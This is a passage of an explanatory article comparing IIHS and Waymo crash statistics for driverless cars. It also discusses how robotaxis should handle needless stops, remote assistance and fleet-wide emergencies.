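The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, separately studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police and 81% fewer injury crashes.

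| | IIHS: police-reportable crashes | Waymo: injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
| **All areas studied** | 68% fewer | 82% fewer |
| **Phoenix** | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| **San Francisco** | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| **Los Angeles** | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| **Austin** | 4% more (small sample) | 84% fewer |

The studies cover different years and different kinds of crash, and Waymo weights the human rate toward the districts where its cars drive most. These differences may explain much of the gap in San Francisco. Both studies support the conclusion that the cars crash less often than people do, but both depend on mileage figures that Waymo provides voluntarily, and other companies do not publish theirs. IIHS also warned that the federal data are not good enough for continuous monitoring as the fleets grow. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's frequent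 changes to its software and cars make firm conclusions difficult.

Waymo's figures for human drivers exclude freeways, so its comparison does not settle the dispute over them. A car can be much safer than a person on city streets and still be unsafe around a freeway closure.

If the cars often braked needlessly, drivers behind them should hit them more often. *Rise of the machines*, the paper on the IIHS study, found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than human-driven ones. Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often than human-driven cars did. The smaller reduction in being rear-ended is unsurprising, since avoiding such a crash is mostly up to the driver behind. Needless braking may still cause some crashes, but not enough for Waymo's cars to be rear-ended more often than human-driven ones.

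Crash rates leave out other harm from needless stops, such as traffic jams and delays to ambulances. Waymo's comparison also includes only crashes in which something touched its car, so it would leave out a collision between two drivers swerving around a stopped robotaxi. The same rule applies to the human figures, but people rarely stop in the middle of a street to wait for instructions. The figures are therefore better evidence of how well the cars avoid crashes than of whether they stop too often.

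### Making the default safe

Whether a car should stay where it is depends on the road. In the earlier example, it should stay if the chance that someone was underneath was more than 0.1%. On a freeway, where fast traffic could hit a stationary car, staying might be 100 times as dangerous as on a city street, which would raise the threshold to about 9%. A rule to always stop or always pull over would therefore be wrong in one of the two places.

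An implanted defibrillator can often wait because many fast heart rhythms stop on their own, but a dark traffic signal may stay dark for hours. A car that predicts it will need help should therefore request it while it still has somewhere harmless to wait, such as before it enters the intersection. Similarly, when a freeway is closed ahead, the safest choice may be to change lanes or exit well before the cones.

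The car also needs a plan for when it gets no answer. At a traffic light that is out, it could wait 20 seconds, then treat the intersection as a four-way stop if its sensors show a clear path, or pull over if they don't. If it may have hit a pedestrian, it should stay still until it gets an answer, unless staying becomes more dangerous than moving.

A company should have enough remote workers for the worst event that could affect many of its cars at once, because average demand is a poor guide to how many requests would come in during such an event. An earthquake could cut power, damage roads and overload the mobile network at the same time, so that more cars need help and fewer can reach a worker. The company can test its staffing by simulating requests from the whole fleet with some workers offline and counting how many cars end up stopped in traffic.
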